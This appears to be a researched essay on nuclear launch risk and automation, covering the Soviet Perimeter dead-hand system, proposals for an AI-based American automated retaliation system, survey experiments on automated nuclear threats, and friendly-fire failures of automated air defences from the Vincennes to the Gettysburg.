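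Under the same formula, halving the number of false alarms reduces the estimated risk by less than half. The model estimates how often a threat assessment conference would become a missile attack conference, and each one that did not lowers that estimate. Sixty harmless conferences give an average chance of 1 in 62, and thirty give 1 in 32. Fewer alarms therefore mean a higher estimated chance that any one of them would escalate. This increase results from having so little data and is not evidence of how officers behave.

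The assumption that alarms are independent also fits the record badly, because one faulty device produced all three alarms between 28 May and 6 June 1980. In a real crisis, a cluster like that would be more dangerous than the same number of alarms spread over several years. Barrett and colleagues accept that the model leaves out many ways to fail, which would make its estimate too low, and that some of its broad ranges probably make the estimate too high. They advise readers to give the ranges and trends more weight than any single figure.

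Other researchers have not agreed on a better method. Hellman, whose work supplied the crisis rate, once favoured detailed models of this kind for estimating the yearly risk of nuclear war. He now prefers to start with a simpler estimate, accurate enough to show whether the risk is acceptable, and to use the detailed models to find ways to reduce it. Barrett wrote for RAND in 2016 that the United States did not appear to use any method consistently to assess the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

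The fault tree is more useful for comparing remedies, because an error in the launch probability affects the figures both before and after a change. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed the other had done so, leaders would have more time to resolve an alarm, and the median annual risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent. If both took their forces off alert half the time without revealing when, the risk would fall to 0.5 per cent.

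## Machines built to order nuclear retaliation, from the 1970s to the 2020s

Leaders facing a doubtful warning could also wait if they knew that their forces would retaliate even after the leaders themselves had died. The Soviet Union began developing its Perimeter system, often called the Dead Hand, for this purpose in the 1970s. Leaders had to enable the system first, and a crew in a bunker probably had to give the final order. The evidence therefore points to a less automatic system than the one in popular accounts, which describe a computer that could start a nuclear war by itself.

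### The weak link between Moscow and the silos

In the late 1960s, Soviet planners considered launch on warning but chose instead to absorb an attack before replying, according to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. One reason was that the Soviet Union had no radars far outside its borders, so it would have detected incoming missiles too late for leaders to decide. Absorbing an attack required strong silos and a way to get an order to them after the enemy had destroyed Moscow.

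The second requirement was a serious problem. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) includes an interview with A. S. Kalashnikov, a missile tester who had advised the Soviet rocket forces. He said that the United States had eight fully protected command centres and the Soviet Union had none. He calculated that only 2 per cent of the silos that survived an all-out attack could launch their missiles. Two Soviet research institutes put the figure at 6 and 10 per cent. Kalashnikov had proposed building new command centres inside mountains, which gave him a reason to prefer a low number, but even the highest estimate meant that most of the surviving missiles could not be launched.

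Nearly all the Soviet officials who spoke to American interviewers after the Cold War said they had believed that the United States was preparing a first strike, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

### How Perimeter worked

According to Podvig, the Soviet launch system was physically unable to carry out a launch order in peacetime unless the leaders first sent a preliminary command. If the warning system signalled an attack, the duty officer at the General Staff would set up a conference call, probably with the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send the preliminary command from their nuclear briefcases. They might do so on evidence too weak to justify a launch, because the order to fire would come later, after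 nuclear explosions, and they could still choose not to give it.

The preliminary command also allowed a reserve command post to order a launch if the leaders no longer could. The post first had to confirm that nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory and that both the leadership and the General Staff's main command post were lost. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) says that the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for explosions, then checked whether a communications link to the leaders still worked.

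Much of what the public knows about the next steps comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on Perimeter and later described it to the journalist Nicholas Thompson. In Thompson's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), Yarynich calls the system "very, very nice". According to a passage from the article that appears in HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, Perimeter also had a timer and would shut down if the link to the General Staff still worked and there were no more signs of attack for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour.

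If the link was dead, authority to launch passed to the crew of a deep bunker. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* quotes Thompson as saying that the person on duty might be a minister sent there during the crisis or a 25-year-old officer just out of military academy. The crew would have a checklist, and their instruments would show that an enemy had just destroyed much of their country. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do in their place, Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

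If the crew gave the order, command missiles would take off carrying radio transmitters in place of warheads. In flight, they would broadcast the launch order to the silos, bypassing every headquarters in between. The Soviet Union tested this on 13 November 1984, launching a missile from Kapustin Yar, in southern Russia. About 40 minutes later, an intercontinental missile left its silo in Kazakhstan. Western satellites observed the launch, but it seemed unexceptional and was soon forgotten, according to Smith (2009), in *The Dead Hand*. Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985, according to West Hawaii Today (2012), whose article about Yarynich calls it "partially automatic".

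### How automatic was it?

Some of the confusion arises because a launch normally needs both people at a command post, who decide to fire, and missile crews, who carry out the order. Perimeter was meant to work without the missile crews. Blair wrote that its radio rockets could launch nearly all of Russia's missiles "without human intervention". A reader quoted this as evidence of an automatic response in the comments on the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006). Podvig, who runs the project, answered that missiles could leave their silos without action by local crews, but that this had little or nothing to do with a machine deciding to retaliate.

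Brief quotations from David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* can also mislead. Lowther and McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists who want the United States to consider a system of its own, cite the book in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019). According to them, Hoffman wrote that the system became "ultrafast and automated" once the Soviet leadership gave the order, so the phrase describes what happened after a human decision.

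An account by Vitalii Kataev, who had worked on missile policy for the Communist Party's Central Committee, is harder to explain away. According to the summary in the blog post *Dead Hand Revealed* (2010), leaders would first lift a block on firing, and sensors would then launch a command missile if they detected a flash, a seismic shock, radiation or a change in air density. *Dead Hand Revealed* mentions no crew between the sensors and the launch.

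Podvig's best evidence against a fully automatic Perimeter is a 1985 memorandum by Oleg Belyakov, head of the Central Committee's department for military industry. Belyakov complained that nobody had paid proper attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" that leaders could activate in a crisis. He would hardly have written this if the system that went on duty that year had already been fully automatic. In 2006, Podvig said flatly that Perimeter had no automatic response. He was more careful in a 2025 paper, writing that outsiders do not know how much freedom the reserve post's crew had, but that Soviet documents show the leadership gave the automatic version too little support and never operated the system that way.

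Kataev may therefore have been describing a design that the Soviet Union never put into use. Even in his version, the machine did nothing until leaders enabled it, so none of these men supports the legend of a computer permanently ready to destroy the world.

Much less is known about Perimeter's current state. In 2009, Thompson told ABC News (*Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*) that it was still in place but on lower alert, and Yarynich told him that Russia kept upgrading it. Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's rocket forces in the 1990s, has since said that it works and has improved. None of them explained who or what now makes the decision in the reserve post. Podvig thinks the basic procedure has probably not changed, although Russian doctrine since 2020 has allowed nuclear use if reliable data show that ballistic missiles are on their way, which would be launch on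 warning.

### The case for a machine that lets leaders wait

Leaders may be tempted to launch on a doubtful warning because if they wait and the attack is real, they could die before giving any order. With Perimeter, a Soviet leader could send the preliminary command and wait. If the alarm was false, no bombs would explode and the bunker crew would never receive authority to fire.

According to Yarynich and another of Thompson's sources, Zheleznyakov, this was the system's main purpose. Zheleznyakov said it was meant "to cool down all these hotheads", as quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. Both men spoke decades later, and Yarynich had helped to perfect the system, so they may have described a kinder purpose than the original planners had in mind. The logic is sound, however. Perimeter relied on detecting nuclear explosions, which neither sunlight on a cloud nor a faulty chip can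 produce. If it had been on duty during Petrov's false alarm in 1983, leaders would have had less reason to hurry.

But this benefit comes from being able to retaliate late, which does not require automation. Missile submarines that survive an attack can provide the same reassurance if they have orders for what to do if their government is destroyed. The benefit also depends on leaders trusting the system. A Soviet leader who doubted the reliability of the command missiles would still have felt pressure to launch early.

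### False triggers and the loss of a chance to stop

According to Podvig, the engineers who designed the Soviet command system wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid collision. That standard would not have covered a launch caused by a false trigger, because the leaders would have enabled the system themselves and the crew would have been following the system's rules.

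One event could satisfy both conditions, nuclear explosions and lost contact, so they are not independent checks. If a single nuclear weapon exploded in Moscow through an accident or terrorism during a crisis, after leaders had enabled Perimeter, the sensors would correctly report an explosion and the leaders would be dead or out of contact. Podvig says that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated for one missile or even one explosion, which they could have taken for an accident. A crew cut off in a bunker would have had far less information to make that judgement.

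As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a country's leaders receive ten serious false alarms in a century. Without a dead hand, they launch in response to 1 in 100 such alarms, but with one they feel able to wait and launch in response to only 1 in 500. The expected number of hasty launches therefore falls from 0.1 to 0.02 a century, a reduction of 0.08.

Suppose also that leaders enable the machine 20 times a century, during the ten false alarms and ten other crises. Each time, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the sensors wrongly indicate a nuclear attack and a 1 in 100 chance that the machine wrongly registers the leaders as dead. If there is a crew, it stops half of the false triggers.

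| How the two checks fail | Crew? | Chance of a mistaken launch each time | Mistaken launches added per century | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | Yes | 1 in 20,000 | 0.001 | 0.079 fewer |
| Independently | No | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.078 fewer |
| Always together | Yes | 1 in 200 | 0.1 | 0.02 more |
| Always together | No | 1 in 100 | 0.2 | 0.12 more |

The result in this example depends mostly on whether the checks fail together. Removing the crew doubles the added risk, but a shared cause of failure makes it a hundred times larger. The machine breaks even when the chance of a mistaken launch is 1 in 250 each time leaders enable it.

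The table also assumes that leaders are fairly likely to launch in haste. Suppose they would launch in response to only 1 false alarm in 10,000 without the machine and 1 in 50,000 with it. The machine would then prevent only 0.0008 launches a century, and even the safest version in the table would do slightly more harm than good. Perimeter therefore looks more valuable if Blair was right about how frightened Soviet leaders would have behaved. If Podvig is right, it had less haste to prevent, though it may have helped leaders keep to their plan of waiting.

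People also lose chances to stop a launch. Before the final order, the timer might shut the system down or the crew might refuse to fire, perhaps because they noticed that Moscow's radio stations were still on the air. A machine would not detect this unless its designers had thought to include it. A surviving leader with no working communications could not cancel the order, and once the command missiles had broadcast it, nobody could call the nuclear missiles back. An automatic reply would also go ahead even if the war could still be ended after a limited attack.

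### A deterrent that nobody knows about

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which created a danger similar to the one in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964). In the film, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy life on Earth if anyone attacks the country, but the machine cannot deter an attack because the government has not yet told anyone about it. An American planner who hoped to prevent retaliation by destroying Moscow would have met both of Perimeter's conditions without knowing they existed.

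In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), Thompson gives three reasons for the silence. The Soviet Union was habitually secretive, its officials feared that the Americans would find a way to disable the system, and they had built it partly to restrain themselves. The last reason partly explains the secrecy, because only Soviet leaders had to know about Perimeter for it to calm them. But while the system was secret, it could not influence American plans. Belyakov apparently saw this, since his memorandum proposed activating the automatic system "with a notification to the adversary".

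Lowther and McGiffin claim that the United States learned of Perimeter and used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not directly target Soviet leaders. If so, the knowledge may not have spread far. Specialists had been publishing articles about the system since the early 1990s, but when Thompson described it to James Woolsey, a former CIA director, Woolsey said, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that."

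Telling the enemy during a crisis that the machine was on would also have been risky. The announcement could have looked like preparation for an attack, and the enemy could not easily have checked whether it was true.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin argued in August 2019 that new weapons were leaving American presidents too little time to respond. They quoted an estimate from an engineer at RAND, an American research organisation, that a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might escape detection altogether and destroy parts of the command system before anyone could use it.

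They consider three other remedies. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, for instance by moving land-based missiles on roads and railways. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed an attack was imminent. Or it could place its own fast or stealthy weapons near its rivals, so that they had equally little time to react and might agree to arms control. The fourth option is an AI system that would detect an attack, choose a response the president had already approved, and direct the forces to carry it out.

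The proposed American system would be much more dangerous than Perimeter, which waited for nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership. The American system would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons, so false warnings like those of 1979 and 1980 could trigger it. It would also do little to calm a leader during a false alarm, because it might fire before the alarm was over. Forces and communications that survive a first strike would address the fear that an attack could destroy the command system, without requiring a launch based on sensor data. Lowther and McGiffin object that this would mean accepting many American deaths before retaliating, but automatic retaliation would not stop the missiles already on their way.

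They acknowledge some of the technical problems, including that AI programs can't learn from repeated nuclear wars the way they learned the board game Go by playing it over and over. They call AI "no panacea" and say their main concern is to make Washington face the shortage of time, whichever option it chooses.

The proposal drew attention quickly. Field (2019) described it in *Strangelove redux*, for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as a plan to give AI control of the launch button. In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) argued that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener wanted a more technical debate. They criticised people who dismissed AI in nuclear command as crazy, but found the call for an "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" too vague.

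Five years after their first article, Lowther and McGiffin answered with more detail in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. Under their proposal, a president would study a range of possible attacks with advisers soon after taking office and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and remind the president of the chosen response that best fit the attack. In automatic mode, it would select that response and authorise it itself. The president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the enemy about the switch.

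Manual mode should be judged separately, because it leaves the launch decision with the president and gives presidents practice that, according to Lowther and McGiffin, they do not get now. Their defence of automatic mode is weaker. They say that several algorithms of different designs would have to agree before data moved forward, and that a human would be brought in if they disagreed. As with satellites and radar, this would help only if the algorithms' errors had no shared cause, such as corrupted data or the same training examples.

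They also point out that none of the roughly three dozen American accidents with nuclear weapons since 1950 has caused a nuclear explosion. But this record is about bombs and their safety devices, which would work as designed and still not stop a launch that the system had authorised by mistake.

### Would an automated threat be more convincing?

A dead hand might also serve an attacker. A threat of nuclear war over a limited conquest is hard to believe when carrying it out would probably mean national suicide. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested that a state could still frighten an opponent by raising the risk that events would get out of control, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that handing the launch decision to a computer could have this effect, because a computer will launch regardless of the consequences unless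 someone programs it to take them into account.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in three survey experiments, reported in *Out of the Loop Again*, which was first released in 2025 and appeared in its final version in January 2026. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030, and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries as soon as NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

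In one version, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, AI would launch a weapon automatically if Russia's warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and the automated version added that the system was switched on. The first experiment also said outright whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped this statement from the later two experiments because it might have exaggerated the difference.

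| | British public, September 2023 | British public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Expected chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39% either way |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower with automation | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower with automation |
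| Expected chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, 20 per cent of participants strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent when the threat was under Putin's control. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent supported military action, so automation did not make the public give in. It also did not make people significantly more afraid of Russia or more willing to spend money on defence. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected both effects, which would have worked against the country making the threat, but they think opinion was already too strong to move much further.

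The MPs' answers are the most relevant to policy and the hardest to explain. Automation made them less willing to defy Russia. The theory said this would happen because automation would make a nuclear attack seem more likely, but the MPs did not think it did. They also saw no significant difference in the risk of an accident, so fear of accidents does not explain the result either. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The experiment tested neither explanation. There were only 117 MPs, and because each one read both versions, some may have guessed what the researchers were comparing.

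We can learn little from the experiments about Perimeter's original purpose, because they concern a threat to use nuclear weapons first. They do suggest that a government might want such a machine for reasons unrelated to surviving an attack. In War on the Rocks, Schwartz and Horowitz warn that an automated threat could help a country like Russia keep NATO from defending an ally. They do not recommend building such a machine, since the threat depends on a real risk of nuclear war.

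The scenario also leaves out the problem of convincing an enemy that the machine exists and is on. A real leader could bluff, or could activate it and not be believed. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, Russia told the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. To make an automated threat believable, Russia would first have to persuade other governments that this was no longer true.

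## Automated air defences that hit the wrong aircraft, 1988–2024

The officers who caught NORAD's false warnings in 1979 and 1980 had a few minutes, direct lines to some of the sensors and several further steps before any launch. An air-defence crew may have one minute, one radar picture and a missile ready to fire. Between 1988 and 2024, American air defences mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner, a British bomber and two US Navy fighters. How far the machine was at fault varied widely. Aboard USS Vincennes in 1988, the crew misread correct altitude data, whereas at Dhahran in 1991 a Patriot battery failed although its crew had made no obvious mistake.

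### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655, July 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, checking reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant ships. Its Aegis system detected an aircraft coming from Iran, which the crew mistook for an F-14 fighter. About four minutes after detecting it, the ship fired two missiles. The aircraft was an airliner, Iran Air flight 655, and all 290 people on board died.

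Aegis correctly measured the airliner's altitude as it climbed after take-off, but some of the ship's crew reported that the plane was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might. Nobody has established for certain why they made this mistake.

The layout of the display may be part of the explanation. According to Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, the screen did not show whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling. During the battle, operators had to work this out by subtracting readings taken at different times, in their heads, on paper or on a calculator. A sailor may also have mistaken the plane's distance, which was falling, for its altitude.

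Another possibility is that the crew read the wrong plane's altitude because Aegis had reassigned the airliner's track number. The Vincennes had numbered the airliner 4474, while USS Sides, a ship working with it, had entered the same plane as 4131. Aegis apparently merged the two tracks under 4131 and, without alerting anybody, gave 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Aegis would have displayed every altitude correctly, but a sailor who then asked for the altitude of 4474 would have received that of the Navy aircraft, which was descending. Kristen Dotterway, a naval officer, reconstructed this sequence in a 1992 thesis, and Ding treats it as plausible but unproven.

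The crew were also under great strain. As Kahn and colleagues point out, they were fighting Iranian boats at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, a year earlier. The Navy and Congress blamed "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously ignore or reinterpret evidence that does not fit. Later studies put more weight on confusing displays and too much information. A Newsweek investigation found that one officer responsible for directing the ship's weapons was uncomfortable with computers and used his screen to hold sticky notes.

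Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked in the mid-1970s for RCA, the company that built Aegis, had foreseen the trouble with the display. He had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier systems of the same type. He wanted the screen to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, and he told Ding he had ended up "literally screaming" at his boss about it. RCA's managers had some good reasons to refuse. The screen had little space, more information could overwhelm the operators, and the width of the radar beam made the rate of climb hard to calculate accurately. The managers also said the Navy had never asked for it.

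The Navy's tests of Aegis were too easy to show how a crew would cope in battle. GAO found that crews could predict roughly what threats they would face in the tests, when they would come and from where. It published this finding three weeks after the shootdown but had done its interviews months before it, so hindsight did not shape the answers.

The crew of the Vincennes identified the target and decided to fire themselves, and they acted against what the machine had measured. It was therefore not a case of automation bias in the usual sense.

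### A clock error at Dhahran, February 1991

A Patriot battery assigned to protect the Dhahran area of Saudi Arabia made the opposite error on 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War. It failed to fire at an incoming Iraqi Scud ballistic missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. Army investigators blamed a timing error in the software, and the GAO published a technical account in 1992.

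A Patriot radar checks a possible missile before treating it as real. After the first detection, the software uses the object's speed and the time to predict where a ballistic missile would be at the radar's next scan. It then searches only a small window around that position, called a range gate. The system keeps tracking if it finds an echo in the window and otherwise drops the first detection as a false alarm.

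The prediction therefore depended on the clock. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, stored the count as a whole number, and multiplied it by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is an endless fraction, 0.000110011…, just as one-third is endless in decimals. The computer kept only 24 bits of it, or about 0.099999905, so each tick was about 0.000000095 seconds too short.

After 100 hours of continuous running, the count had reached 100 × 60 × 60 × 10, or 3.6 million ticks. The total error was:

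3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud covers several hundred metres in a third of a second. GAO calculated how far the window moved as the hours passed.

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the search window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.03 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.16 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 687 |

The prediction depended on the short interval between two clock readings, so an error common to both would almost have cancelled out. By the usual account, the slow clock's error did not cancel because programmers had put a more accurate conversion into some parts of the software and left the old one in others, so the computer was in effect subtracting a time on one clock from a time on another.

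The Army had known about the fault since 11 February, when Israeli forces reported that the window moved by 20 per cent of its width after eight hours. At that rate it would be half a width off after 20 hours, which was enough to lose the target. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. Programmers finished a correction on 16 February, but it did not reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the attack. Meanwhile, the Army warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long was too long. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in about a minute.

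According to Ding, specialists gave the correction low priority because they did not expect anyone to run a Patriot for so long without restarting it. Engineers had designed the system to move often so that Soviet forces could not find it, rather than to guard one place continuously. The battery might have missed even with an accurate clock, since analysts still dispute how many Scuds Patriot stopped in that war.

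### Three Patriot incidents in Iraq, 2003

The Army nevertheless came out of the Gulf War with great confidence in Patriot, especially in its automatic mode. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he writes that a contractor's engineer told him the mode's logic came from Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to fight the opening minutes of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where it would meet few friendly aircraft. Patriot worked much lower, among friendly aircraft that could look like threats.

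Early studies, including Hawley's, advised against using automatic mode for aircraft, and the Army's first instructions to units forbade it. This changed in 1991, when crews faced Scuds and did not have time to carry out every step of a ballistic missile engagement by hand. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war. Hawley says the Army still went on to reduce its crews' training and the experience it required of them.

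In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, considered them a substantial success in that role. They engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, destroying eight and probably the ninth. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, and an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery. The board found that it often had too little data to determine exactly what had gone wrong.

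On 23 March, a Patriot battery's software misclassified a British Tornado bomber as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The battery was not generally allowed to attack aircraft, but it could defend itself against such missiles. The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

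IFF did not identify the Tornado to the crew as friendly. The Defense Science Board reported that Mode IV, the encrypted form in use, performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises. The board was "puzzled" that such a well-known weakness had never attracted enough support for a proper repair. The British inquiry also thought that the Tornado's own IFF equipment had probably failed, and found that the battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler mode that could have served as a check.

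It is less clear whether the battery was in automatic mode. In the British account, the crew decided to fire, which suggests semi-automatic mode. Hawley seems to imply that it was automatic, in which case the crew would have had the same minute to stop the shot. The mode mattered little if the crew believed the label. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but the Army had not corrected the software or covered the problem in training.

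**The F-16.** Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, destroying its radar but injuring nobody. The Patriot had classified the F-16 as worth tracking closely but did not fire, so its operating mode made no difference. The pilot could not use IFF to check whether the battery was friendly, because IFF does not identify radars to aircraft. A pilot who thinks a missile battery is aiming at him has only seconds to act, and this one had grounds for alarm because Patriots had regularly been locking on to friendly aircraft. One pilot said afterwards that they "had no idea where the Patriots were".

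**The F/A-18.** After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted targets checked again before any battery fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode for ballistic missiles but ordered the launchers into standby, so the system could select a target but not fire at it. In early April, a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Interference had created the false track. When several nearby Patriot radars tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could combine to look like a missile's path.

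The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, and only the launchers' standby setting was stopping them from firing, so the first launcher to become ready fired at once. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot in the rush.

The interceptor carried its own small radar, which it switched on as it approached the place where the missile should have been. It found a US Navy F/A-18 there and hit it, killing the pilot. Hawley doubts that the crew knew they had hit an aircraft. IFF could have done little to prevent this, because the system had classified the track as a missile and there was no aircraft on that track to question. The crew had very little time but could still have aborted the interceptor in flight, and an Army board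 recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so. Hawley considered this unfair because it judged the decision by information that looks clear only in hindsight.

The Air Force then barred the batteries from firing at anything, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile can arrive before the Air Force approves a shot. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles at defended areas.

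### Four thousand friendly flights for every missile

The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days in which Patriot engaged nine missiles, and described this as a ratio of 4,000 friendly to one enemy. With so many friendly flights, even a low rate of misidentification by the software could endanger coalition aircraft.

Suppose that the software recognises 99 per cent of enemy missiles and wrongly labels only 0.1 per cent of friendly flights as missiles. For every real missile, there would be 0.99 correct alarms and 4,000 × 0.001 = 4 false ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is genuine is:

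P(missile | alarm) = 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 4) ≈ 0.20

About four alarms in five would therefore be wrong. In a heavy missile attack with one friendly aircraft for each missile, the same software would be wrong in about 1 alarm in 1,000. The board similarly found that largely automatic operation, with crews who had learned to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

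Patriot's record in Iraq was much better than these invented figures. It engaged nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 2 of its 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were mistakes. There were 41,000 flights, which makes one mistaken engagement for about every 20,000 flights. To reduce the mistakes to 1 in 100 engagements with the same traffic, Patriot would have had to make only one for about every 450,000 flights.

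These rates are rough. A flight might have passed several batteries or none, and the board thought that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would make the error rate per observation far lower. The calculation also fits the Tornado better than the F/A-18, because the software mislabelled the Tornado, while the battery that hit the F/A-18 fired at a track produced by radar interference. More friendly aircraft would still have made the F/A-18 accident more likely, by creating more chances for radar interference and for an interceptor to hit one of them.

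### The gun at Lohatla, October 2007

An automated weapon can also kill its own side without misidentifying a target. During an exercise at Lohatla in South Africa on 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft gun fired out of control and killed nine soldiers. The gun could aim and fire under computer control, and some early press reports suspected the software. The South African military's inquiry blamed a broken pin that let the barrels swing sideways towards the neighbouring crews, which would make the accident a mechanical failure rather than a targeting error by an autonomous weapon. The cause remains in dispute.

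### The Gettysburg and the Super Hornets, December 2024

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after both of its crew members had ejected. The Navy published its investigation a year later, along with three others from the same deployment (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*, 2025).

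The Gettysburg was responsible for the carrier group's air defence, but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. It had rejoined three days earlier, and its crew took no part in planning that day's attack on the Houthis, the Yemeni group that had been firing on ships in the area. The carrier group's air defence plan had been neither fully approved nor fully circulated, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

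Two systems that should have marked the jets as friendly were unreliable. Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, was down from about six in the evening until just after nine. Identification friend or foe (IFF) had been failing intermittently for weeks, sometimes showing old information and sometimes matching replies to the wrong radar tracks or to none. The sailors on watch did not know that IFF was down that night.

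Other sources of information failed as well. The Houthis struck back with drones and missiles sooner than the Navy expected, so commanders reassigned some returning strike aircraft to hunt for them. The change surprised the Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors to question it. The ship then reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored full coverage only shortly before the shooting. A radar plane overhead had trouble with its radar. Some radio messages from the returning aircraft went unanswered, and people on the Gettysburg thought every friendly plane had already landed.

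The two Super Hornets therefore appeared as "unknown", and the ship then misidentified them as Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles. The published findings do not make clear how much the software contributed to the misidentification, but it was the captain who decided to fire.

The crew of the first jet saw the missile rise and assumed it was aimed at a drone until it turned towards them. The second crew saw the explosion, then another missile coming at them. They switched on their afterburners and waited with a hand on the ejection handle until the missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two plane-lengths behind them. Someone had called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The Gettysburg had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

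The investigators concluded that the captain's decision was wrong "when measured against the totality of information available". They also found that he had a poor understanding of the situation, that his team could not help him correct it, and that people at several levels could have prevented the shooting. The Navy removed him from command in January 2025 but did not publish what action it took regarding anyone else.

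The short official summary, which SeaWaves reprinted, lists only human causes: too little training together, too little cohesion across the group, and crew members who did not challenge a mistake forcefully enough. The full investigation describes a larger role for the equipment. Navy officials told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet and was partly caused by software, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

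### Training, organisation or software?

Hawley argues that people are bad at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right, because they lose concentration and then know too little about the situation to step in. An Army general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Training should prepare crews for that minute, but before 2003 the Army taught them drills and told them to trust the system. In Hawley's view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

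Hawley has a stake in this account, because he warned the Army about the problem in an unpublished paper in 1992. But he wrote it 11 years before the accidents, and a member of the Army's investigation team told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened". Experiments on automation bias can test the psychology more directly than a handful of accidents.

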